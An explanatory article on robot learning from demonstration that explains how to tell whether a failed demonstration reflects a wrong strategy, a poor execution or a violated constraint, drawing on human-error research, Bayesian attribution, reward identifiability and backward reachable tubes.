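# Why a demonstration failed: telling a wrong strategy, a poor execution and a violated constraint apart

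## Three causes of a failed demonstration

Learning from demonstration is a way of teaching a machine a task by showing it the task instead of programming every step. A person might guide a robot arm through a motion, or drive a car while a computer records the steering. Each recorded attempt is a demonstration, and the person or machine that produced it is the demonstrator. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, describe the method as a way for people with no technical background to teach a robot much as they would train a co-worker.

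A robot that learns a task from only a few demonstrations depends heavily on their quality. It might watch someone lift four plants out of a tray and then have to lift out the rest. But people often knock things over, stop halfway, or reach the goal by a path that nobody should copy. Discarding these attempts is easier than learning from them, because the right lesson depends on why each one failed.

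### Reward and constraint

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a cup is and how far it tilts. An action is what the demonstrator does in that state, such as the next small movement of the hand. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$. The learner's ultimate goal is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

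The simplest way to get a policy from a demonstration is behaviour cloning, in which the learner is trained to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. It also copies the demonstration's faults. Other methods use the demonstration to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do and to avoid, and then work out a policy from that. They need a way to write down goals and constraints.

Aims go into the reward, a number that says how well a step or an attempt serves the task. Prohibitions go into constraints. A constraint is a condition that must hold however much reward one could gain by breaking it, and a per-step number called the cost measures how far an attempt is breaking it: zero in a permitted state, more than zero in a forbidden one. The usual model that holds both is the constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process the current state and action determine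 the probabilities of the next state, and each step brings a reward. The constrained version adds the cost and a limit on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon$$

The chosen policy $\pi$ has the highest expected total reward $r$ among the policies whose expected total cost $c$ stays within the limit $\epsilon$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that a policy could produce, and $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller version with several constraints and an extra term that favours varied behaviour.

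A prohibition folded into the reward as a penalty can stop working when the rewards change. Suppose a learner loses one point for each second of a trip and five points for entering a forbidden space, and a short cut through that space saves three seconds. The short cut saves only three points, so the learner goes the long way round. If someone is in a hurry and each second takes off four points, the short cut saves twelve points and the learner goes straight through. Liu and colleagues show how to rewrite a constrained problem as a single reward by subtracting a weighted penalty for violations, but the right weight depends on the rewards, so it has to change whenever they do. A constraint stays the same when the task changes, so a learner that has inferred one from a demonstration can apply it to the next task.

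The limit $\epsilon$ also affects what a single attempt can show. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the constraint is hard, and any visit to a forbidden state violates it. If $\epsilon$ is larger, the constraint is soft, and the policy may have a high cost on some trajectories as long as the average stays within $\epsilon$. One bad trajectory therefore doesn't show that the policy violates a soft constraint. References to "a forbidden state" below assume a hard constraint.

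### The spilled cup

Suppose someone wants to teach a household robot to bring coffee. She carries a full cup across a desk by the short route, which passes over an open laptop, and the cup tips and spills partway along. The robot has recorded every position of the cup and every movement of her hand, and it could explain the spill in three ways.

Perhaps the space above the laptop is off limits. In that case the attempt was wrong as soon as the cup crossed the laptop's edge, and it would have been just as wrong if nothing had spilled. The lesson is never to enter that space, whether with this cup, a watering can or a bowl of soup.

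The short route may be allowed but still be a bad plan. For example, it might bend so sharply around the raised screen that a full cup spills even when carried skillfully. The robot should then take another route, at least with full cups.

Or the route is fine and her hand shook, and the robot should take the same route more steadily.

A robot that settles on the shaky hand will go back over the laptop, which is exactly what it must not do if the space is off limits. A robot that wrongly settles on the forbidden space will detour round the laptop for good. The choice among these readings is called attribution, the assigning of a failure to one of its possible causes, and it needs definitions tight enough to apply:

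- A *strategy error* occurs when the chosen plan would usually fail even if the demonstrator carried it out as intended.
- An *execution error* occurs when the plan was sound but the demonstrator performed an action other than the intended one.
- A *constraint violation* occurs when the attempt enters a forbidden state or uses a forbidden action, whether or not it completes the task.

Anyone who knows the rule can check for a constraint violation by reading the recorded states. Strategy and execution errors depend on what the demonstrator meant to do and how the plan would have gone on other attempts, which no sensor recorded. A constraint violation can therefore occur together with either of them, but they cannot occur together, because an execution error by definition requires a sound plan. Someone who carries out a bad plan clumsily has made a strategy error, since better execution would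 not have saved the plan.

The word "usually" makes the definition of a strategy error imprecise. A route on which a full cup spills in a third of crossings does not meet the definition, but few people would recommend it if the cup never spills on the longer route. Whoever applies the definition has to decide how often a sound strategy may fail, and the answer will depend on whether the cup holds coffee or acid.

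### Hard cases

A demonstrator can enter a forbidden state by accident. Suppose she is moving a cup around a laptop, as the rule requires, when she sneezes and the cup passes over the keyboard. This is a constraint violation, because the cup entered the forbidden space, and an execution error, because she did not mean to put it there. The learner needs both labels, because "execution error" alone gives it no reason to treat the space above the keyboard differently from any other, and "constraint violation" alone may lead it to conclude that she planned to cross. Such accidents are also a problem for inverse constraint learning, which infers unknown constraints from the behaviour of someone who respects them. The version that Liu and colleagues survey assumes that the demonstrations satisfy the constraints, and a single accident like this makes that assumption false.

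A bad plan can succeed by luck. The bend round the screen spills most full cups, but today the coffee arrives. By the definition this is still a strategy error, although nothing failed. In "The Nature and Varieties of Human Error", a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason warns against judging the thinking behind an action by its outcome, since luck can rescue a poor plan or wreck a good one. A learner that sorts demonstrations by outcome will count this one as a success and copy the route.

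A demonstration can complete the task and still fail because it broke a rule. Carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop violates the constraint even if nothing spills, the coffee ends up where it should and the reward is high. Reason describes a real case in his next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. British Rail's rule book prohibited shunters, the workers who couple wagons, from standing between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. But some shackles were too short to connect except at the moment when the wagons met and the buffers squeezed together, so the shunters stayed in the gap to couple them, and every year some of them died there. Nearly all of those attempts would count as good demonstrations if judged only by whether the wagons ended up joined.

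A good plan can also fail by chance. Suppose the route is sound and the hand is steady, but a colleague walks into the desk. None of the three causes applies, so a learner that must always pick one will pick wrong. In a Markov decision process such failures are ordinary, since the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, and the learner should change nothing. Medicine also allows for such cases. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* separates injuries caused by errors, which are preventable, from injuries caused by factors nobody could have prevented. But if people bump into the desk all day, a plan that doesn't account for them is a bad plan.

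A demonstrator may fail on purpose, as when a teacher tips a cup of coffee over a laptop to show a robot what not to do. She does exactly what she intends, so she makes no execution error, and if her goal is to show a spill, her plan works. Her plan can be judged only against a specified goal. If the goal is to deliver coffee, tipping the cup is a strategy error, and the robot is right to avoid it. The robot can still go wrong in its demonstrator model, its assumption about how the demonstrator chooses plans and how accurately she carries them out. If the model assumes that people always pursue the task as best they can, the robot would conclude that she thought tipping the cup was a reasonable way to deliver coffee. People can also cause a failure on purpose while following every rule. Reason describes British train crews who deliberately made the timetable fail by insisting on every break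 they were due, so that trains ran late and ended the day scattered across the country.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

Psychologists sorted human failures along similar lines long before researchers wanted robots to learn from them. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. One of his examples is a driver who means to stop at the fish store but follows the usual route home instead. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection, and treated errors in choosing goals or making decisions as a separate subject.

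Reason's classification covers both. If the person did not intend to act at all, the act was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, the person made a slip, or a lapse if the trouble lay in memory. If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, the person probably made a mistake, which is a failure of planning. A physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, and a doctor who adjusts a dosage with the wrong formula has made a mistake.

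Slips and lapses correspond fairly well to execution errors, and mistakes to strategy errors. The fit is poorest when someone misreads the situation. Norman describes a text editor that treated typed letters either as text or as commands. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was waiting for commands destroyed the whole manuscript. Norman counts this as a slip because the user meant to insert a word and did something else. But the user typed exactly the intended letters, and typing them at that moment was bound to end badly, which makes it a strategy error. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on how finely one describes an action. For a robot, that choice largely depends on what the recording equipment captures. If it records hand movements, the intended action is an intended movement.

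The real disagreement is over the word "violation". For Reason, a violation is usually a deliberate departure from safety rules, though seldom a malicious one. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure, and an error as an action or decision that the person did not intend. A constraint violation in the sense defined above need not be deliberate. Reason describes a 1982 accident in Wales in which a driver took a double-decker bus along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. The driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Reason treats this as a slip, the intrusion of a strong habit, and under HSE's definition it was not a violation. It was still a constraint violation, because a tall vehicle entered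 a space that no tall vehicle may enter, and that is the important fact for a machine learning to drive buses.

A person can also break a written rule without violating a constraint. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure required everyone to muster in the accommodation area, and most of those who obeyed died. A group of divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the foot of the platform and reached a rescue boat. James Reason calls this a correct violation. The divers violated no constraint, because the muster instruction was a written rule, and a bad one for that fire, rather than a condition that had to hold whatever the stakes. A learner that treats every written rule as a constraint will infer prohibitions that should not exist.

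A practical reason to leave intention out is that it is hard to determine. Even investigators who can interview a bus driver have trouble telling the categories apart. HSE cautions that a single failure may fit either a slip or a mistake, and that people often misclassify mistakes caused by poor training as violations. A learner that has only a recorded trajectory has less evidence than an investigator, and it still has to stay out of the forbidden space.

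### The teacher's skill and the teacher's judgement

Sena and Howard describe three ways in which a person can teach a robot badly. The teacher can give an incorrect demonstration, which is not an example of the target skill. The teacher can also give an ambiguous demonstration, which adds little or nothing to what the robot has already seen, or stop too early and leave some states undemonstrated. Sena and Howard attribute incorrect demonstrations to a lack of skill in giving them. For example, the teacher may handle the robot clumsily or forget halfway through which object he or she had chosen. They attribute the other two failures to poor judgement of how much the robot has learned so far.

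Both of these causes are execution errors. Sena and Howard's model includes the teacher's own idea of the task, which could be mistaken, but they do not list a mistaken idea among the reasons for an incorrect demonstration. They also do not separate constraint violations from other errors. In their first experiment, people taught a robot to move through a small maze, and a good path had to begin in the start zone, avoid the obstacles and end at the target. A path that cut through an obstacle and a path that stopped short of the target received the same label, incorrect.

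Sena and Howard concede that it may be hard to pinpoint why a demonstration was incorrect, but they offer a way to detect incorrect ones. They measure the share of the task that the robot can perform before and after each new demonstration, and treat the demonstration as suspect if the share has not increased. The test is imprecise, because a redundant demonstration also leaves the share roughly unchanged.

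In Sena and Howard's second experiment, 36 people at a plant nursery taught a robot arm to pull plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Across all the sessions, they counted 10 demonstrations in which the participant went for the wrong plant and 150 that were ambiguous. None of the 10 came from the group whose robot replayed each demonstration right after seeing it. Sena and Howard suggest that the replay helped people catch their own errors. That is plausible, but each group had only nine people, and the other three groups made only three or four such errors each, so the difference could easily be luck.

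How they found those 10 matters more than the number. Before each demonstration, the participant pointed at a plant and the experimenter entered it into the system as the target. A smooth reach to the neighbouring plant would be a flawless demonstration of picking that plant, and it counted as an error only because the participant had already pointed at a different one.

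## Why the trajectory alone does not reveal the cause

A robot that learns from recordings is rarely shown the target beforehand. It has to infer what produced the recorded positions and movements.

### Many explanations for one record

The argument that this can't be done from the record alone has four steps:

1. What a demonstrator does depends on her goal, the constraints she respects, her beliefs about how things will behave, how well she plans, and how accurately she carries out the plan.
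2. The trajectory contains only the combined result.
3. A change in one of these factors can offset a change in another.
4. So different combinations can produce the same trajectory, and closer study of it will not separate them.

The same trajectory can result from different errors. Someone who wrongly believes that a cup has a lid can tilt it by the same angle at the same spot as someone who knows it has none but has a weak wrist. The first person made a strategy error and the second an execution error.

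Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, write most of the first step as a chain of probabilities. At each moment $t$ a person has a current goal $g_t$, a plan $p_t$ and an action $a_t$, and the world responds with a state $s_t$:

$$P(g_t\mid g_{t-1},g_0),\quad P(p_t\mid s_{t-1},p_{t-1},g_{t-1}),\quad P(a_t\mid s_t,p_t),\quad P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)$$

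Each of the first three links can go wrong. The person may get the original goal $g_0$ wrong, for example by building "firey" when she meant to spell "fiery". She may look only a few moves ahead. Or she may plan well but drop a block. The chain leaves out false beliefs and constraints because Alanqary and colleagues assume that the person and the observer share one model of the environment, and they include no forbidden states.

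Different combinations of factors can explain the same trajectory, but some are less probable than others, so the trajectory does carry some evidence about the cause. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without her keys. If she turns back after one step, an observer may attribute the step to a stray movement. If she gets as far as the bus stop, bad planning is more likely, since a stray movement would have to happen dozens of times in a row. But to say how much more likely, the observer needs to know how often people slip and how often they plan badly, which the trajectory does not show.

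Even when the demonstrator plans faultlessly, their behaviour provides too little information to determine everything that produced it. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the number of knowns and unknowns in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, behaviour supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. The rewards, the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and the discount factor $\gamma$ come to $1+|S|(|A|-1)+|S|^2|A|$ unknowns. For ten positions and four moves, that is 30 known numbers and 431 unknown ones. On beliefs in particular, an observer can only partly identify an agent's model of the world from what the agent does (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, 2025).

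### The spilled cup in numbers

The spilled coffee shows how much the missing numbers matter. All the figures here are invented for illustration. The robot starts by giving its three explanations of the spill equal probability. It assumes the demonstrator has some idea which one is true, so she takes the short route with probability 0.2 if it is off limits, 0.5 if it is a bad plan and 0.9 if it is a good one. Once she takes it, the attempt fails with probability 0.9 if the plan is bad and 0.3 if it is good. If the space is off limits, the probability of failure is 1, because entering it is already a failure.

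Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause $c$ after the attempt:

$$P(c\mid \text{short},\text{fail})=\frac{P(c)\,P(\text{short}\mid c)\,P(\text{fail}\mid \text{short},c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(\text{short}\mid c')\,P(\text{fail}\mid \text{short},c')}$$

The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for each cause is the product of its two probabilities divided by the sum of the three products. The products are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.27, and their sum is 0.92.

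| Cause | Takes short route | Then fails | After one failure | After one failure, ignoring the choice of route | After a failure, then a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space is off limits (constraint violation) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Bad plan (strategy error) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Good plan, unsteady hand (execution error) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

After one failure, a bad plan is the most likely single cause, but the other causes together are slightly more likely. If someone had told the demonstrator which way to go, her choice of route would provide no evidence, and the robot should leave it out of the calculation. A forbidden space then goes from the least likely cause to the most likely, even though the recorded movements are the same.

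More failures don't make the two calculations agree. After ten failed attempts by the short route, the first gives a bad plan a probability of 0.99, while the one that ignores the choice of route gives a forbidden space a probability of 0.74. In the first calculation, each further attempt makes a forbidden space less likely, because a demonstrator who half knew the rule would not keep taking that route. In the second, each failure makes it slightly more likely, because a forbidden route always fails and a bad one fails only nine times in ten.

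A success is more informative. If the second attempt takes the same route and succeeds, the first calculation raises the probability of execution error to 0.88 and rules out the forbidden space. Ruling it out depends on who judges success, because a robot that checks only for spills will count a dry crossing as a success even if the space is off limits. If a cup is just as easy to carry through the forbidden space as along a good route, spills and dry crossings are equally likely under both explanations, so the outcomes can't separate them. Only the choice of route can, and if someone else made that choice, the two explanations are still equally likely after a thousand crossings.

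### Watching for longer

Whether a learner could settle the matter by watching the demonstrator forever depends on what it may assume about her competence. Assume first that she plans perfectly, apart from random variation of a known kind, and that the learner knows how actions lead to states. Rawat and Rust explain that many rewards still fit her behaviour equally well. Take any function $h$ that attaches a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ with

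$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}h(s')\,P(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

Let $h$ be 10 above the laptop and 0 elsewhere, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. A cup that enters the space above the laptop gains 9 points, loses 1 for every step it stays there, and loses 10 when it leaves. With discounting, these gains and losses cancel exactly, so the demonstrator behaves as before. A learner that recovered $r_h$ would still conclude that moving over the laptop is worth 9 points. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that demonstrations determine the reward only up to such a function, however many there are.

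Watching the same agent in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can then identify the reward, up to a constant, if the two environments respond differently enough to the agent's actions. In the coffee example, a lid would change how the cup responds. Someone who goes round the laptop with an open cup but straight across with a lidded one was avoiding spills, while someone who goes round with both is probably respecting a rule.

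All of this assumes that the demonstrator is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. They prove that every reward function belongs to such a pair, whatever the policy, because $p$ can be the planner that outputs $\pi$ for any reward.

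So the behaviour alone excludes no reward function at all. Armstrong and Mindermann write out three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always outputs $\pi$. She wants nothing and carries coffee over laptops out of pure habit.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The reward $R_\pi(s,a)$ is 1 if $\pi(s)=a$ and 0 otherwise, and the planner $p_g$ picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. She wanted to make exactly the movements she made, spill included.
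- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The signs are reversed, with $-p(R)$ defined as $p(-R)$. She disliked every movement she made and made it because she always picks the worst option.

The reversal also works on sensible pairs. If "she wants the coffee delivered and is fairly competent" fits her behaviour, so does "she wants it spilled and is bad at spilling it". Armstrong and Mindermann do not treat constraints separately, but a constraint can also be made to fit her behaviour. If every action has a reward of zero and every action she did not take is forbidden, then she followed the only permitted path.

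The choice matters because the learner acts on the result. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the learner adopts, there is a reward function under which that policy does at least half as badly as the worst possible pairing of policy and reward function. The learner can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the observed behaviour.

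Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A program that contains the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour can run the planner on the reward to get $\pi$, and a few more lines turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs. Those pairs are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so a sensible pair and its mirror image are about equally simple. Penalising running time as well as length does not help much, because the habit planner runs as fast as the policy itself.

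The last step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is that the sensible pair is clearly longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this and support it with informal arguments. A sensible pair must encode how large each bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any particular answer includes judgements that the behaviour does not determine.

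### Objections to the simplicity result

The conjecture is the weakest part. A sensible pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, since the behaviour comes from a complicated brain. The same reasoning would also count against using simplicity in physics. Anyone can replace the laws of nature and the starting state of the universe with an empty start and one law that lists everything that ever happens, but few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

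That is a fair objection, and it may defend simplicity against the habit planner. It helps less with the mirror image, whose program differs in length from the original's by only a few lines whether or not the conjecture holds. Which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language. Attribution also requires more than prediction does. Any pair can be used to predict what the demonstrator will do next, because they all imply the same behaviour. But a robot meant to deliver coffee better than she did has to identify which part of her behaviour to copy and which to correct.

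Another objection is that people often agree about why someone failed. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions.

An experiment by Alanqary and colleagues shows how people can use such assumptions to infer a goal from a failed attempt. Observers watched an animated figure go after one of three gems in a maze with locked doors and single-use keys. In one animation, the figure used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, which put the gem out of reach. The 18 participants included in the analysis picked red as the goal as soon as that door opened. A model whose only source of error was random action noise shifted towards yellow, the one gem still reachable without a key. A model with both planning and action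 mistakes matched the human answers well across all 16 animations, with a correlation of 0.87, but did slightly worse than the noise-only models when the figure's only errors were false steps.

The observers had a lot of help. They knew the map and that the goal was one of three gems, and they only had to name the goal, not say whether the plan or the action had gone wrong.

### What the theorem does not cover

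Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further watching adds nothing. A robot that has seen one spilled cup knows much less and can still learn from repeated, noisy attempts. In the table, one dry crossing tripled the probability of an execution error, but that increase depended entirely on the assumed probabilities. Repetition shows how much the hand's path varies. Treating the average path as intended and the variation as error is an assumption about the demonstrator, though a plausible one, since people rarely tremble on purpose.

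The assumption is less safe if she is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees only such a demonstrator's actions and tries to infer her reward. One model assumes only that her average shortfall from the best she could have done shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is her latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. In the other model, she is more likely to choose actions she estimates to be more valuable, and her estimates converge on the true values. The observer can then also recover the sizes of the rewards by counting how often she takes each action, provided their total is fixed.

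In the coffee example, if she tries the short route a few times and then settles on the long one, the long one is better. The weaker model does not determine how much better, so it cannot distinguish a short route that is slightly worse from one that is strictly forbidden.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the goal is known. Armstrong and Mindermann consider inferring the planner and the reward together, but a robot often knows that the coffee is supposed to arrive, which rules out the habit, the wish to spill and the other degenerate rewards. Rawat and Rust describe researchers who used a known goal in a study of professional tennis players. A server's reward is plausibly 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the researchers could infer servers' beliefs about their chances from where they aimed, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. Knowing the goal doesn't tell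 the robot whether the demonstrator chose a bad route or slipped off a good one, but it lets the robot check whether a route would achieve the goal.

A verdict from outside the trajectory, such as "never carry anything over the laptop", also adds information if the robot assumes that people tell the truth. It has to assume this because speech is behaviour too, and a person who always says false things would produce the same sentence. The assumption is normative, but it is small and makes every later verdict usable.

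When the demonstrator is a program, an investigator can inspect its code. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants his money, her program estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are good. If she wants to flatter him, it estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls if they are bad. Both versions call, so only the code distinguishes them, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest.

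Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, discuss software agents that use a language model to carry out long tasks. Researchers often explain these agents' failures by having a person or another model read the finished transcript and name what went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that such a label cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. For example, one catalogue they cite lists poor checking of results as a kind of failure, but poor checking was also frequent in successful runs. They want researchers to freeze the agent and its environment partway through a run, change only the suspected part of the agent's history, and let the agent continue.

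Their test shows how easily a rerun can mislead. They saved 24 states of a benchmark in which tools fail at random, then restored them without changes. The restored runs diverged from the originals in 9 of the 24 cases at one failure rate and 20 at a higher one, because the saved copy did not include the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, all 24 matched. Without that check, an investigator could have attributed a chance difference to the change in history. An exact rerun is not possible at all for a physical demonstration by a person, such as carrying a cup of coffee.

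### What can break the tie

Some methods assume the cause of the failure. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learns a task from one video of a person failing at it. The method keeps the motion up to the last useful point before the visible failure begins, and learns the rest using a reward for the intended goal. This works when the early part was sound. If the demonstrator had carried the cup smoothly over a forbidden laptop and then tipped the cup, the robot would keep the path over the laptop.

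*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of robot policies into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. It labels a confirmed failure "Indeterminate" if it fits neither category. The categories cover only observable errors, which is sensible because a gripper that closes on the basket instead of the cloth may have been aiming at the cloth.

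To do better than this, a learner needs information from outside the one failed trajectory. There are five main kinds:

- Verdicts. Someone who knows the rule can tell the robot that a dry crossing was wrong, which no spill sensor will reveal. A verdict on the whole attempt still leaves open which step was to blame.
- Contrast with successes. If every cup that arrived safely went round the laptop, the route is suspect. If several went over it without trouble, the hand is. Inverse reinforcement learning from failure, which infers a reward from failed and successful attempts together, takes this approach, and its developers acknowledge the same ambiguity about what a failure means.
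- Repetition. Nine spills in ten crossings point to the plan and three in ten to the hand, as long as the demonstrator is not getting better in the meantime.
- Known dynamics. A robot that can simulate how coffee moves in a cup can run the route a thousand times with a steady hand and count the spills. This tests the plan directly, but it gives no hint of a prohibition.
- A demonstrator model. The robot needs one to turn any of the other evidence about a person into a cause, because the model supplies probabilities like those in the table. A wrong model can make it more certain of the wrong answer as the evidence grows, as ten failed crossings must have done in at least one of the two calculations above.

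## Forbidden states and states from which failure is unavoidable

To attribute a failure, a learner first has to find the part of the trajectory that needs explaining. That part may come before the forbidden state, which anyone who knows the rule can find in the recording. Failure may have become unavoidable several seconds earlier, and the demonstrator may have done everything right from then on.

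### A car and a tree

Suppose a tree has fallen across a narrow road and a car is heading for it. There is no room to steer round, so the driver can only brake. A car that moves at speed $v$ and slows at a constant rate $b$ stops within a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 25 m to stop if its brakes slow it at 8 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs only 6.25 m, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If worn brakes slow it at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s.

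The driver is doing 20 m/s with good brakes, and she starts braking 22 m from the tree, as hard as the car allows. She hits it at $\sqrt{20^2-2\cdot 8\cdot 22}\approx 6.9$ m/s. A learner has to keep three places on her trajectory apart:

- The forbidden state is the collision itself, at 0 m.
- Between 25 m and the tree, nothing she did could have prevented the collision.
- At 25 m she had her last chance, because full braking from there would have stopped the car just in time.

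She braked three metres too late, which at that speed is 0.15 seconds, and for the remaining 22 m she did the best she could. A learner that blames the steps closest to the collision will therefore wrongly conclude that hard braking near trees is a mistake. Any error she made was at least 25 m from the tree, and possibly much earlier. At 10 m/s she could have braked at 22 m and stopped with more than 15 m to spare, so the error may be the speed she chose on the previous bend.

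### The failure set and the tube

Control engineers call the set of states in which a constraint is already broken the failure set, $\mathcal F$. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and all the states from which the system can no longer be kept out of it. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, define both for a system whose state changes as $\dot s=f(s,a,d,t)$, where $a$ is the control, such as braking, and $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road. Let $\xi(t)$ be the state at time $t$ if the system starts in $s_0$, the controller follows the policy $\pi_a$ and the disturbances follow $\pi_d$. Then

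$$\mathcal S^{\text{safe}}=\{s_0:\ \exists\,\pi_a\ \ \forall\,\pi_d\ \ \forall\, t\ge 0,\ \ \xi(t)\notin\mathcal F\},\qquad \mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)=\mathcal S\setminus\mathcal S^{\text{safe}}$$

A state is safe if, starting from it, some way of controlling the system keeps the system out of the failure set forever, whatever disturbances occur. All other states belong to the tube.

For the car, the state is the distance $x$ to the tree together with the speed $v$. If coming to rest against the bark counts as safe, the two sets are

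$$\mathcal F=\{(x,v): x<0\},\qquad \mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)=\{(x,v): x<v^2/2b\}$$

The failure set depends only on where the tree is, but the tube also depends on the car's speed and brakes. The driver's margin is $x-v^2/2b$, and the tube is the region where it is negative. When she started braking, it was −3 m. For systems too complicated for a formula, engineers compute such a margin by treating the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game, where the controller steers the system away from the failure set and the disturbance pushes it towards the set.

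"Unavoidable" is slightly too strong when there are disturbances, because the tube is defined for the worst disturbance. If oil on the road might cut braking to 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s is in the tube when it is 30 m from an obstacle, even though it would stop with 5 m to spare on a clean road.

The tube also depends on what counts as part of the system. The formula assumes that braking can start at once, but a common allowance for a human driver's reaction is 1.5 seconds, or 30 m at this speed. A driver who has only just seen the tree therefore cannot avoid hitting it from less than 55 m away, compared with 25 m for a computer with no delay.

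### Safe drivers reveal the tube

Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from demonstrations that respected it. In the version that Qadri and colleagues analyse, the learner knows the reward. It alternates between training a policy to earn as much reward as possible under its current guess of the constraint and revising that guess to penalise states that the policy visits and the expert does not. The learned constraint therefore forbids high-reward behaviour that the expert never showed.

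Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma showing that safe demonstrations can't single out the failure set as the constraint. An expert who avoids the failure set and an expert who avoids the whole tube have exactly the same best policies. Anyone who enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so a policy that avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube. A policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, because the failure set is part of the tube. "Don't hit the tree" and "never drive at 20 m/s within 25 m of the tree" therefore allow the same driving, and a learner can't tell from any number of good drives which rule the driver had in mind.

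They then prove that, under ideal conditions, a single round of the algorithm recovers the tube:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and maximises the reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The bonus makes it visit every state at least occasionally.
2. The expert has the same bonus and obeys the constraint, so it visits every state outside the tube and none inside.
3. The learner trains a classifier to tell its own states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score $\hat c(s)=\log\big(\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)/\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)\big)$, where $\rho$ measures how often each of them is there.
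4. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes and finite everywhere else, so the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

If the learner spends 2% of its time in some state and the expert spends 1%, the score is about 0.7. If the learner spends 0.01% of its time there and the expert spends none, the score is infinite.

This depends heavily on the second step. Real experts don't visit every permitted state, and Qadri and colleagues concede that such coverage is hard to guarantee. Demonstrations of several tasks help because together they cover more states. The lemma also assumes that entering the tube always leads to failure, which is true only if there are no disturbances or if they are always worst-case. For example, a driver who passed the 30 m mark at 20 m/s on a road that might have been oily, but wasn't, would produce a safe demonstration that enters the tube.

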